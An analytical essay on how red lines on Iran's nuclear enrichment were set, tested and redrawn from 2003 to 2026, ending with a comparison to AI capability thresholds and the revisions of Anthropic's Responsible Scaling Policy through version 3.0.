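Grossi and Araghchi tried to repair the arrangement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 by agreeing on procedures for inspecting every declared site. By November, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November, the IAEA's board asked for a full account of the uranium and centrifuges, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day. Iran did let inspectors into almost all of the 13 declared facilities that had not been bombed. After war resumed in 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power reactor, most recently in September.

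The demand for zero enrichment regained legal force on 28 September 2025, when the snapback procedure restored the old UN sanctions and the Security Council's six resolutions ordering Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran calls the move "null and void". Its officials have said that Iran stopped enriching because of the damage to its plants, so it may be complying with the order despite rejecting it, but no inspector can confirm this.

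In February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its treaty obligations conditional on the removal of threats. Iran still had a practical reason to worry about inspections. They had once lowered the risk of an attack, but in 2025 Israel bombed plants that inspectors had visited two or three days earlier, and Iran's enemies would learn from a new inventory what had survived and where.

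### The tunnels at Isfahan

Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed "a bit more than 200 kg" of the 60 percent uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, with some also at Natanz, according to the news explainer *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). The Isfahan material is the largest share anyone has located, but it is slightly less than half of the 440.9 kilograms. It would be most of what remains only if the bombing destroyed at least a few dozen kilograms elsewhere. The Isfahan material contains about 120 kilograms of U-235, nearly five significant quantities.

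The estimate rests on what inspectors knew before the bombing and on satellite images. In February the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, and asked to count the material as soon as possible. It made the same request in November. The traffic is weak evidence that the material was moved, since the vehicles might have been clearing rubble. But the whole stock weighed only about 650 kilograms as UF6, so a few lorries could have moved it.

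The agency's other concern at Isfahan is Iran's fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before Israel attacked and inspectors have never seen. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in a report of 13 November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" and did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had said in February that the plant had also been attacked, but not whether it contained uranium. The agency offered to examine the plant's design in Tehran if Iran would not allow a visit, and in November it was still asking for the documents.

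Diplomats and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) place the plant, they think, inside the same tunnels as the uranium. If they are right, Iran could move uranium from storage to the centrifuges without satellites seeing it. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency fears such a transfer. It is unclear whether the plant could run. The Institute describes the tunnel complex as heavily damaged, while the explainer of October 2026 describes it as largely unscathed. Both could be true if the bombs closed the entrances but left the rooms behind them intact, but no independent observer has been inside.

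The Institute also watches Pickaxe Mountain, an unfinished tunnel site near Natanz, as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge programme. Iran has refused inspectors access there as well.

### Geneva and the second war

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present to advise on verification. Iran had offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium in return for sanctions relief. The value of the offer depended on how far Iran would dilute. By the arithmetic used earlier, making one significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 125 SWU from 60 percent material, 550 from 20 percent and 1,750 from 5 percent. Diluting to 5 percent, or reactor grade, would have multiplied the remaining enrichment work by about fourteen, while diluting to 20 percent would have multiplied it by only about four. In either case, inspectors would have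 had to weigh the uranium first to know whether Iran had diluted all of it.

The second round ended without a deal, although the mediator spoke of progress, according to a PBS note accompanying AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The two sides had arranged technical talks in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. As in June 2025, the attack came between rounds of negotiation, and nobody had reported that Iran had crossed an enrichment threshold. In April the White House said the aim was to ensure that Iran "never acquires a nuclear weapon" and to destroy its missiles, its navy and its ability to support armed groups abroad, according to Outlook India's *‘We’re Not Going To Trade Words For Actions’*.

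Accounts of what the attacks did to the nuclear programme conflict. Vilches Arguello (2026) reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* that, after two months of war, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attacks had crippled Iran's work on weapons, wrecked important facilities and killed key personnel. The IAEA's June report describes much lighter damage at the enrichment sites. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at the underground Natanz plant and to other buildings there that had no nuclear role. Attackers severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab, near Arak, and hit a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The agency's account of the 2026 attacks mentions no new damage at Fordow or Isfahan.

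These findings are compatible, because the Institute mainly assessed weapons work and the IAEA described declared sites. On enrichment, the evidence favours the IAEA's narrower account. The enrichment plants suffered their heavy damage in June 2025, and the 2026 war added little that outsiders can see. Satellites can't show what happened underground, so this conclusion is provisional. Neither account suggests that the second war disposed of the uranium at Isfahan.

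In June 2026 Vice President JD Vance negotiated a provisional peace with Iran. The Arms Control Association writes that the resulting memorandum ended the war, but Araghchi says that fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire, and The Times of Israel's *Vance* describes an agreement that quickly fell apart. In mid-November American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island while Bahrain was shooting down Iranian drones, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, and the United States was blockading Iran by sea.

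### From zero to a "meaningful" cut

Iran Herald's *JD Vance dismisses Iran's peace talks denial* quotes Vance as saying at the start of July that the thing to destroy was Iran's ability to enrich uranium, "which has been destroyed". In October he told Reuters that, to end the war, Iran would have to "do something meaningful on their enrichment capacity". He asked why a country that did not want a weapon needed 60 percent fuel, and called this a "very basic threshold issue". He wanted Iran to reduce that capacity and would not accept a promise to do so later.

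Vance did not mention zero enrichment, which had been the American red line since May 2025. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) found it unclear whether he had dropped the demand or was describing a preliminary step. DeCamp's *Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment* (2026), published by the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, interpreted his remarks as dropping it and noted that Iran had offered to reduce its enrichment before the war. If DeCamp is right, the war gained the United States nothing on the enrichment level. But his interpretation assumes that Vance deliberately left out zero enrichment, and Vance was speaking to a reporter during an election campaign.

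It was also unclear what Iran was supposed to reduce. Not even Israel was alleging that Iran was enriching at the time, so any cut would have to be measured against its capacity before the bombing. The October explainer suggests that a cut could mean a lower enrichment level, a smaller output or fewer sites. Each would have a different effect, and the IAEA no longer had a baseline centrifuge count.

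A limit on capacity also does little while the 60 percent uranium exists. At about 6 SWU a year each, 170 IR-6 centrifuges could turn some of it into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in six to seven weeks. They have only about a fifth of the capacity that the JCPOA allowed at Natanz. An agreement that cut capacity far below the JCPOA limit could therefore still leave Iran closer to a bomb than it was in 2016, unless the agreement also dealt with the stock.

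By late November the softer position had either lapsed or never been policy. Washington was asking for written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to an unnamed source cited in the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The demand was again for zero, covering the stockpile as well as enrichment. The report relies on that source alone, and no American official had publicly reconciled it with what Vance said in October.

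### Iran's own red lines

Iranian officials had begun to call their own limits red lines. On 20 November Araghchi told an Iranian newspaper that Tehran's red lines included keeping enriched uranium in the country, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026). The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council had said much the same earlier that month, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei also said Iran was not prepared to suspend or reduce enrichment to get an agreement (Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026)).

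Iran's refusal to give up enrichment goes back to the first European talks. Its refusal to export uranium is a harder position than it took in 2015, when it shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Russia was still offering to take the material in November 2026. Iran has reason to decline, since it could not easily get back uranium sent abroad. According to the Hindustan Times, Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it within a couple of months and the fighting began again.

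These are conditions for a deal, like Witkoff's "even 1 percent", and Iran attached no punishment to them. They are easier to maintain than most American and Israeli lines because Iran can maintain them by doing nothing. They also leave some room for compromise. Araghchi said Iran would negotiate over its 60 percent uranium and that a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a wider settlement. He did not rule out dilution inside Iran.

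### Access or removal

Enforcing a ceiling on a stockpile requires a starting figure and a record of everything that has gone in or out since. The IAEA has the starting figure but does not know how much uranium the bombs destroyed, how much Iran moved, or whether Iran has enriched any of it further.

If Iran readmitted the inspectors and they weighed 350 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 91 kilograms of the old stock, enough for two bombs, would be missing. It might be under rubble at Fordow or Natanz, or Iran might have hidden it. Some might have leaked as UF6, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as a dust that nobody could collect and weigh. An error of 10 percent would be unsurprising for material recovered from a bombed plant, and 10 percent of the old stock is 44 kilograms, slightly more than the 42 that the agency counts as enough for one bomb. So a limit of,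 say, four bombs' worth would mean little, because nobody could show that Iran was under it.

A government that worries about the quantity can demand access, so that inspectors can work out as far as possible how much uranium there is, or it can demand the removal of all the uranium. Removal has two advantages over a ceiling. Inspectors can weigh the uranium on arrival, and it stays out of reach if Iran later expels them. A limit of zero is also simpler to judge, because a single hidden cylinder breaches it, whatever the total.

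But removal reduces the danger only from the uranium that Iran hands over, and weighing that uranium does not show how much Iran has kept. Only a search can find the rest, so the American demand for elimination depends on access that Iran is refusing. Diluting the uranium in Iran has the same weakness, and Iran could enrich it again if it kept enough centrifuges. However, dilution would respect Iran's red line on exports and leave no declared 60 percent uranium.

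On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded information on the stock and access to the sites, in a resolution that Iran rejected (Press TV's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026)). On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A similar referral in 2006 led to sanctions, but those were already back in force by the time of the 2026 vote, and Russia and China, which voted against the new referral, can veto any further measure. Later that month Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" that could begin before any agreement.

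### Early December 2026

The two governments' positions, as officials stated them or as the press reported them that autumn, were these.

| Subject | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No highly enriched uranium; by one report, a written promise not to resume enrichment at all | No suspension or reduction as the price of a deal, though a "fair" formula is possible |
| Existing stock | Eliminate it | Negotiable, but none may leave Iran |
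| Capacity | A "meaningful" cut, made and not merely promised | No cut offered |
| Inspection | Full access, as the safeguards agreement requires | Only within a wider agreement and once the military threat ends |

Israel's position was also in doubt because its government might change. Neither side won a clear majority in the 27 October election, and the president asked Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff, to form a government to replace Netanyahu's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *خصوم نتنياهو يتحركون لإلغاء تشريعاته بعد فوزهم برئاسة «الكنيست»* (2026).

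Trump, whose party had lost ground in the midterm elections, wrote on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on domestic matters. But in early December Vance was meeting Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate the messages they carried to Tehran, the Hindustan Times reported in *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials* (2026). An American official told Axios that no negotiations were taking place. Iran wanted sanctions lifted and the naval blockade ended first, and Washington refused to make concessions just to start talks. Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*, which relays the Axios report, adds that Trump would not decide his next steps on Iran before the new year.

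## Why some thresholds held and others were redrawn

Between 2003 and 2026, governments set ten main limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran agreed to two of them in return for sanctions relief, and the rest were demands or threats.

| Who set it, and when | Limit | Reason given | How Iran tested it | Response | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European governments and the United States from 2003, the Security Council from 2006 | No enrichment | To keep Iran from learning to run centrifuges | Enriched to about 3.5 percent in April 2006 | UN sanctions, sabotage | Unannounced tolerance of reactor-grade enrichment |
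| Israel, 2004 to 2009 | The "point of no return", later the "technological threshold" | Iran would no longer need outside help | Ran its first cascade in 2006 and 3,300 centrifuges by 2008 | Sabotage, calls for sanctions | The zone of immunity |
| Israel, 2011 | Plants too well protected to bomb | Israel would lose its chance to act | Began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow in January 2012 | No attack | Netanyahu's 2012 line |
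| Obama from 2008, and later presidents | No nuclear weapon | The weapon itself was the danger | Came within weeks of enough material for one | Sanctions, talks, later air strikes | Nothing; the White House repeated it in 2026 |
| Netanyahu, September 2012 | One bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium, put at 225 to 260 kg of UF6 | Outsiders could see enrichment but not weapons work | Held up to 196 kg as gas and converted the rest | No attack | The interim deal |
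| Iran and six powers, November 2013 | No enrichment above 5 percent, no 20 percent gas | To hold while talks continued | Complied | Limited sanctions relief | The JCPOA |
| Iran and six powers, July 2015 | 3.67 percent and 300 kg of UF6 | A year's warning of a breakout | Complied until July 2019, then exceeded both | Sanctions, which Washington had already restored | No agreed limit |
| Bolton, May 2019 | One year's breakout time | To keep the warning the JCPOA had given | Cut it to perhaps 2.7 months by early 2021 | Sanctions, no attack | "No nuclear weapon", and 90 percent |
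| Israel and three European governments, 2023 | 90 percent | Iran had no civilian use for it | Built up 440.9 kg at 60 percent | Air strikes and renewed UN sanctions in 2025, both below the limit | Zero |
| Trump administration, May 2025 | No enrichment | Enrichment "enables weaponization" | Refused to dismantle its plants | Air strikes in 2025, war in 2026 | A "meaningful" cut, then by one report zero again |

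Britain, France and Germany shared Israel's red line of 90 percent enrichment. According to Foreign Affairs (2024), they threatened in 2023 to restore UN sanctions if Iran enriched to weapons grade or sent missiles to Russia, and Iran responded by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The European threat was unusual because they specified the penalty. When the sanctions returned in September 2025, shortly before the right to restore them lapsed, Iran's highest declared enrichment level was still 60 percent.

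### Scoring the lines

The next table rates each limit on the four weaknesses that Altman and Miller describe. Iran could evade any of the limits with a secret plant, so the incompleteness column covers only what Iran could do at declared sites.

| Limit | Arbitrary | Imprecise | Incomplete | Unverifiable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enrichment, 2003 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Iran broke it in 2006 |
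| "Point of no return", 2004 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Israeli officials kept moving it |
| Zone of immunity, 2011 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | It lapsed without an attack |
| No nuclear weapon, 2008 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No known crossing |
| One bomb's worth at 20 percent, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No clear crossing |
| 5 percent and no 20 percent gas, 2013 | No | No | No | No | Iran complied |
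| 3.67 percent and 300 kg, 2015 | Yes | No | No | No | Iran complied until 2019 |
| One year's breakout time, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Iran passed it by early 2021 |
| 90 percent, 2023 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Force came first |
| No enrichment, 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | Iran refused |

The scores predict well how Iran would get around a limit. Netanyahu's 2012 line did not cover centrifuges and left unclear whether uranium oxide counted, and Iran added centrifuges at Natanz and converted uranium gas to oxide. The 90 percent line did not cover uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran stockpiled.

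How conspicuous a limit is, and whether a state must cross it to enrich uranium for a bomb, are poor predictors of whether it will hold. The demand for zero enrichment did best on both counts, but Iran broke that limit within three years of the first European request and rejected it again in 2025. The most arbitrary limit, 3.67 percent, held for three and a half years, including more than a year after the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal.

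That figure was arbitrary, but this mattered little because Iran had agreed to it in writing. The JCPOA limits were also precise enough, as the negotiators had wanted, for inspectors to identify a breach of 2.2 kilograms on the day they measured it. But once the United States had withdrawn the sanctions relief, Iran no longer had much reason to comply, and better wording would not have given it one.

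The 2012 line did better than its scores suggest. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) reports that Israeli officials indicated after the speech that the limit was 240 kilograms, slightly less than the figure Netanyahu later gave. Whether or not the line deterred Iran, its imprecision allowed Netanyahu to deny in 2013 that Iran had crossed it and let both governments avoid a confrontation.

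The 90 percent limit was the clearest threat against Iran's growing programme, but it failed because the government that drew it did not wait for Iran to cross it. The scores help a government judge whether the other side can evade its limit, but they cannot be used to predict whether the government that drew the limit will wait until it is crossed.

### What moved the lines

Governments rarely gave up a red line because they had found a fault in it. Steinitz criticised the "point of no return" in 2005, but it was back in use by 2009.

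The drawbacks of enforcement better explain why some thresholds held and others were redrawn. They kept the Reagan administration from enforcing its 5 percent enrichment limit on Pakistan and kept the response to Iran's first enrichment mild.

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, describes a similar calculation in the war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Under an understanding reached that summer, Iran was limiting its accumulation of 60 percent uranium and restraining attacks by its allies on American forces. Within months it had abandoned both commitments. Washington still held off on resuming sanctions on Iranian oil, and it discouraged European governments from censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024. Western diplomats said Washington feared that Iran would respond by enriching more uranium and widening the war.

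By June 2025, the weakness of Iran's allies and air defences had made an attack less risky, and Israel and the United States struck that month. The risk to the attackers therefore predicts the timing better than Iran's enrichment level does.

Elections changed several limits. The JCPOA's limits lost American support because Trump won in 2016, and Iran agreed to the interim deal soon after Hassan Rouhani became president. Hymans and Gratias quote the political scientist Mehran Kamrava, who contrasts Iran's relative conciliation under President Mohammad Khatami with its belligerence under his successor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. But leaders also changed their own lines. Under Netanyahu, Israel's limit was one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20 percent, then officials indicated 90 percent in 2023, and he demanded complete dismantlement in 2025. Witkoff's limit went from 3.67 percent to zero in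 a day.

Iran's progress made some red lines pointless. Its first cascades, for example, defeated the purpose of a suspension. This explains why the tolerated level of enrichment rose from zero to reactor grade and then to 60 percent. It cannot explain why governments twice demanded a much lower level, even though Iran's programme was larger in 2013 than in 2012, and larger still in May 2025.

Governments sought stricter limits when they had become willing to concede or risk more to get them. The six powers gave Iran sanctions relief in 2013 and 2015. In 2025 the Trump administration also offered relief, but it was prepared to risk a war as well. Limits tended to rise when Iran had already exceeded them and no government would accept the concessions or risks needed to push it back. Elections mattered mainly because they changed who decided whether those concessions and risks were worthwhile.

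### Is a bomb's worth of uranium a bomb?

Hymans and Gratias reject Netanyahu's premise that a significant quantity is as good as a bomb, because they expect that Iran would test a weapon first if it chose to become a nuclear power. The test and the preparations for it would give a clear signal. If Iran instead built weapons secretly and never tested one, outsiders might not know when it had succeeded, and the last safe point to stop it would be when it had enough uranium for a bomb.

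They thought a test much more likely. Of the ten states they count as having acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel almost certainly deployed them without testing. South Africa and Pakistan are disputed, but there is evidence that South Africa tested secretly in 1979, and Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf said his country had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. A weapon deters only if others believe it works, and early designs often fail. Two American administrations had credited North Korea with one or two weapons because of its plutonium, until its first test fizzled in 2006.

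Israel's undeclared and untested arsenal depended on conditions that Iran lacked. The memory of the Holocaust made Israelis reluctant to debate the bomb openly, and strong state institutions kept the secret. In 1969 the United States agreed to tolerate the undeclared arsenal. Israel had no nuclear rival in the region to impress, and French help, reportedly including data from French tests, gave its scientists confidence in an untested design. Iran's factions quarrelled, and its politicians discussed the bomb openly. Iran also routinely tested new missiles before deploying them.

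Lebovic accepts much of this but thinks the test standard has a serious weakness, because a state could enrich a large amount of uranium, hide it in many places and only then test. An attacker would face more targets and might hesitate to strike a country that could already have several weapons.

The record supports Hymans and Gratias's doubts about using a significant quantity as a threshold. Iran had more than ten significant quantities by June 2025, and no government has shown that it built a weapon. Japan, they point out, has had thousands without building one. But inspectors have since lost track of Iran's stock, which is close to the situation Lebovic described, and a red line at testing would give no warning of what Iran does with the uranium before a test. Hymans and Gratias's forecast that Iran would test applies only if Iran decides to build a weapon, so events have not yet shown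 whether it is right.

### Numbers and intentions

Lebovic argues that disputes over where to put the line are disputes about what Iran wants. People who think a bomb would bring Iran little benefit prefer a distant or vague limit, while people who expect Iran to use one, or to threaten its neighbours with it, want an early limit. As evidence, he notes that Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran but cause much less alarm. The United States signed a civil nuclear agreement with India after India had tested weapons.

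He found the same evasion in the argument over the JCPOA. A year's warning was longer than the United States needed to move its forces into position but too short for new sanctions to take effect, which he took as a sign that Washington was unsure whether it would act. Critics of the deal assumed that Iran was impatient enough to cheat but patient enough to wait fifteen years. Supporters thought that Iran needed exceptionally strict limits at first but did not explain why it would be safe to relax them later.

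The United States left the deal while Iran was complying, and Iran then exceeded the limits openly and in stages. Neither account fits these events. The 2025 dispute fits Lebovic's argument better, because Israel and the American intelligence agencies accepted the IAEA's figures but disagreed about whether Iran had begun to make a weapon.

Intentions would still make a poor red line, because outsiders can misjudge them and they can change. Lebovic himself cites the 2002 American estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In Brewer's account, Iran's attitude changed during 2024. In January its officials presented the ability to build a bomb as a sufficient deterrent. In April the general responsible for protecting its nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear doctrine. By late 2024, Brewer argues, Iran was toning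 down its public rhetoric while quietly advancing its weapons-related work. The enrichment level stayed at 60 percent throughout, so monitoring an enrichment limit would not have revealed any of these changes.

### Lines that shift

In *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (The American Interest, 2012), Asculai argued that a red line ought to require a response. He wrote that governments lose credibility with Iran, and with the Gulf states that depend on them, when they let Iran cross their red lines and then draw new ones.

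Iran's advance to 20 and then 60 percent in 2021 fits Asculai's argument that unenforced red lines weaken later threats, since Iran had crossed earlier limits without being attacked. But it then stayed at 60 percent for more than four years, which suggests it still gave the threats some weight, though it may not have wanted weapons-grade uranium yet. By Asculai's reasoning, Israel's threats should have been least credible in 2025, after two decades of unenforced lines, but Israel attacked that year. Its past restraint was a poor guide to what it would do once an attack became less dangerous.

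His forecast of what would lead to an attack has held up better. He doubted that crossing a line would trigger one and expected the decision to come from "an intuitive assessment of the situation" by American or Israeli leaders. That describes Netanyahu's public case for the June 2025 attack fairly well.

In May 2012 the IAEA reported particles at Fordow enriched to up to 27 percent, which Iran attributed to technical causes beyond the operator's control. Asculai also asked what the United States would do if this were a real breakout and the agency's inquiry took longer than the breakout. When inspectors found particles at 83.7 percent there eleven years later, Iran again gave a technical explanation, blaming fluctuations, and again nobody imposed a penalty.

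Iran had the same difficulty with its own threat to build a bomb. In response to Iran's missile attack of April 2024, Israel destroyed air defences guarding a nuclear site but spared the site itself. In October Israel hit a building that Iran had once used for high-explosives tests, and in June 2025 it bombed the enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, but no government has reported that it carried out the threat.

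### One line or several

Michael Singh, of the Washington Institute, disagreed with Asculai about whether governments should draw red lines at all. In *Defining Our Red Lines* (2012), he argued that red lines help diplomacy and prevent war if there are enough of them to close every route to a bomb. He wanted them to cover the stockpile, the enrichment level, centrifuges, inspectors' access and secret sites, and thought governments could announce them or convey them privately.

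He predicted with some accuracy how Iran could avoid a single limit. It could adjust its pace by converting 20 percent uranium to fuel, as it did in 2012 and 2013. It could make small batches at a higher level without first accumulating a bomb's worth at 20 percent. A prominent Iranian legislator had already spoken of 60 percent uranium for submarines, and Iran began enriching to that level in 2021. Iran could also cut inspectors' access in steps that would look too modest to justify a strong response, as it did between 2021 and 2023.

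Singh's claim about diplomacy is harder to test. The JCPOA combined most of the limits he wanted and lasted longer than any of the threats about enrichment levels. But it also gave Iran sanctions relief, so its success does not show that several threats would have worked without a deal, which nobody has tried. Governments would also have had to decide whether enforcing each additional line was worthwhile, and they usually decided that enforcement was not.

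There is some evidence that private warnings influenced Iran. American and European officials told Brewer that they had confidentially warned Iran about its growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Between January and March 2024 Iran diluted a little of that stock, reducing it for the first time, but not by enough to change breakout time. American aircraft had also just struck 85 targets linked to Iran and its allies in Iraq and Syria, after a militia killed three American soldiers, and an IAEA board meeting was approaching. The warnings may have mattered less than either the strikes or the meeting.

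### Does a limit license what lies below it?

Obama's advisers and Lebovic both objected that a state will go right up to an exact limit, or "snuggle up" to it, in Lebovic's phrase.

Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent after April 2021 fits this pattern well. In November 2023, immediately after an IAEA board meeting ended without a censure, Iran sped up production again and went back to connecting its centrifuges in a way that made weapons-grade enrichment easier. Two months later the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran had achieved deterrence "without having to violate any rules and regulations". Israel responded similarly to Iran's threat in April 2024, when it hit the defences around a nuclear site but not the site itself.

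Yet Iran also expanded enrichment when no one had set a limit. It made its first tonne of low-enriched gas before anyone had named a limit on that material, and it went from 3.67 to 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2021, when nobody was threatening force at a stated percentage. It also did not always go up to the limits that were set. In February 2018 it held little more than half the uranium that the JCPOA allowed. In November 2013 its stock of 20 percent gas was 78 percent of Netanyahu's limit if that limit is taken as 250 kilograms, or 87 percent if it is taken as 225.

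The evidence suggests that a limit can keep a state from exceeding the quantity it names, while work it does not cover continues. This is a stronger reason to make limits more complete than to avoid announcing them. It also matters whether a state gains anything by staying below the limit. Under the JCPOA, keeping a smaller stockpile helped Iran protect its sanctions relief, but after 2021 a larger one gave it bargaining power.

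A state that goes right up to a limit can also make the limit useless to the government that set it. Brewer cites the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who argues that a state gains the most bargaining power from its nuclear programme when it can produce fissile material but is not much closer to a bomb than that. Beyond that point, its threats become more believable but its promises of restraint less so. By 2025 Iran could have enriched to 90 percent within days, so its stopping at 60 percent gave Israel very little time to respond. The Carnegie Endowment adds that specialists have no agreed definition of the nuclear threshold or way of measuring it. Iran therefore had no agreed standard for judging how close was too close.

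Asculai worried about states crossing red lines without punishment, but in June 2025 Iran was struck without having crossed the line that Israeli officials had indicated. A deterrent threat depends on the other side believing that it will be left alone if it complies, and the strikes gave Iran less reason to believe that about any enrichment percentage. This may help explain why Iran has since been unwilling to export its uranium.

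Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, he says he is confident that no country will see Iran as a success to copy. Iran was also losing its allies and air defences in those years, so its nuclear programme cannot explain the whole decline in its security. Other governments could also draw a more dangerous conclusion, that Iran's mistake was to stop short of a bomb.

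## How thresholds on AI capability have been set and revised, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards, halt or respond in some other way. Unlike a threat against another state, most of these thresholds bind the company that wrote them, and that company usually decides whether it has reached one. Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can count before anyone knows what the model can do.

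### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to have each level in place before its models became dangerous enough to need it. If its safeguards fell behind, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the wording of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the promise as also covering deployment.

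Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In a later post, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that by the time its models reached those levels, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that one company could not manage alone.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found small lapses, which it lists in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also replaced fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

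That revision also weakened one threshold. In 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. From 2024, the same ability would only prompt more testing and preparation. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold as a placeholder while it studied the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability required ASL-3.

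Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that helps state weapons programmes of moderate means. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, mainly to keep its models from helping people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. But that month it also relaxed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for states, and the revision extended this exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor.

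### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the general promise to pause.

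Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. The old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate the research of top teams, for example, it recommends that every developer be able to resist even the strongest states' attempts to steal a model. Anthropic itself promises more monitoring, published risk reports and projects to improve security.

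Its accompanying post gave two further reasons. Some models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and American politics had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing a report by the RAND research institute that called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". It said that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy would have undermined the policy's purpose.

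An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would delay if it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, but only while it kept a significant lead. It would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards and its own were weaker. It does not promise to delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic thought that situation likely enough to prepare for, and a promise to pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage there.

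The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Critics could answer that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to be tempted, and that the 2023 pledge was meant to help Anthropic resist competitive pressure.

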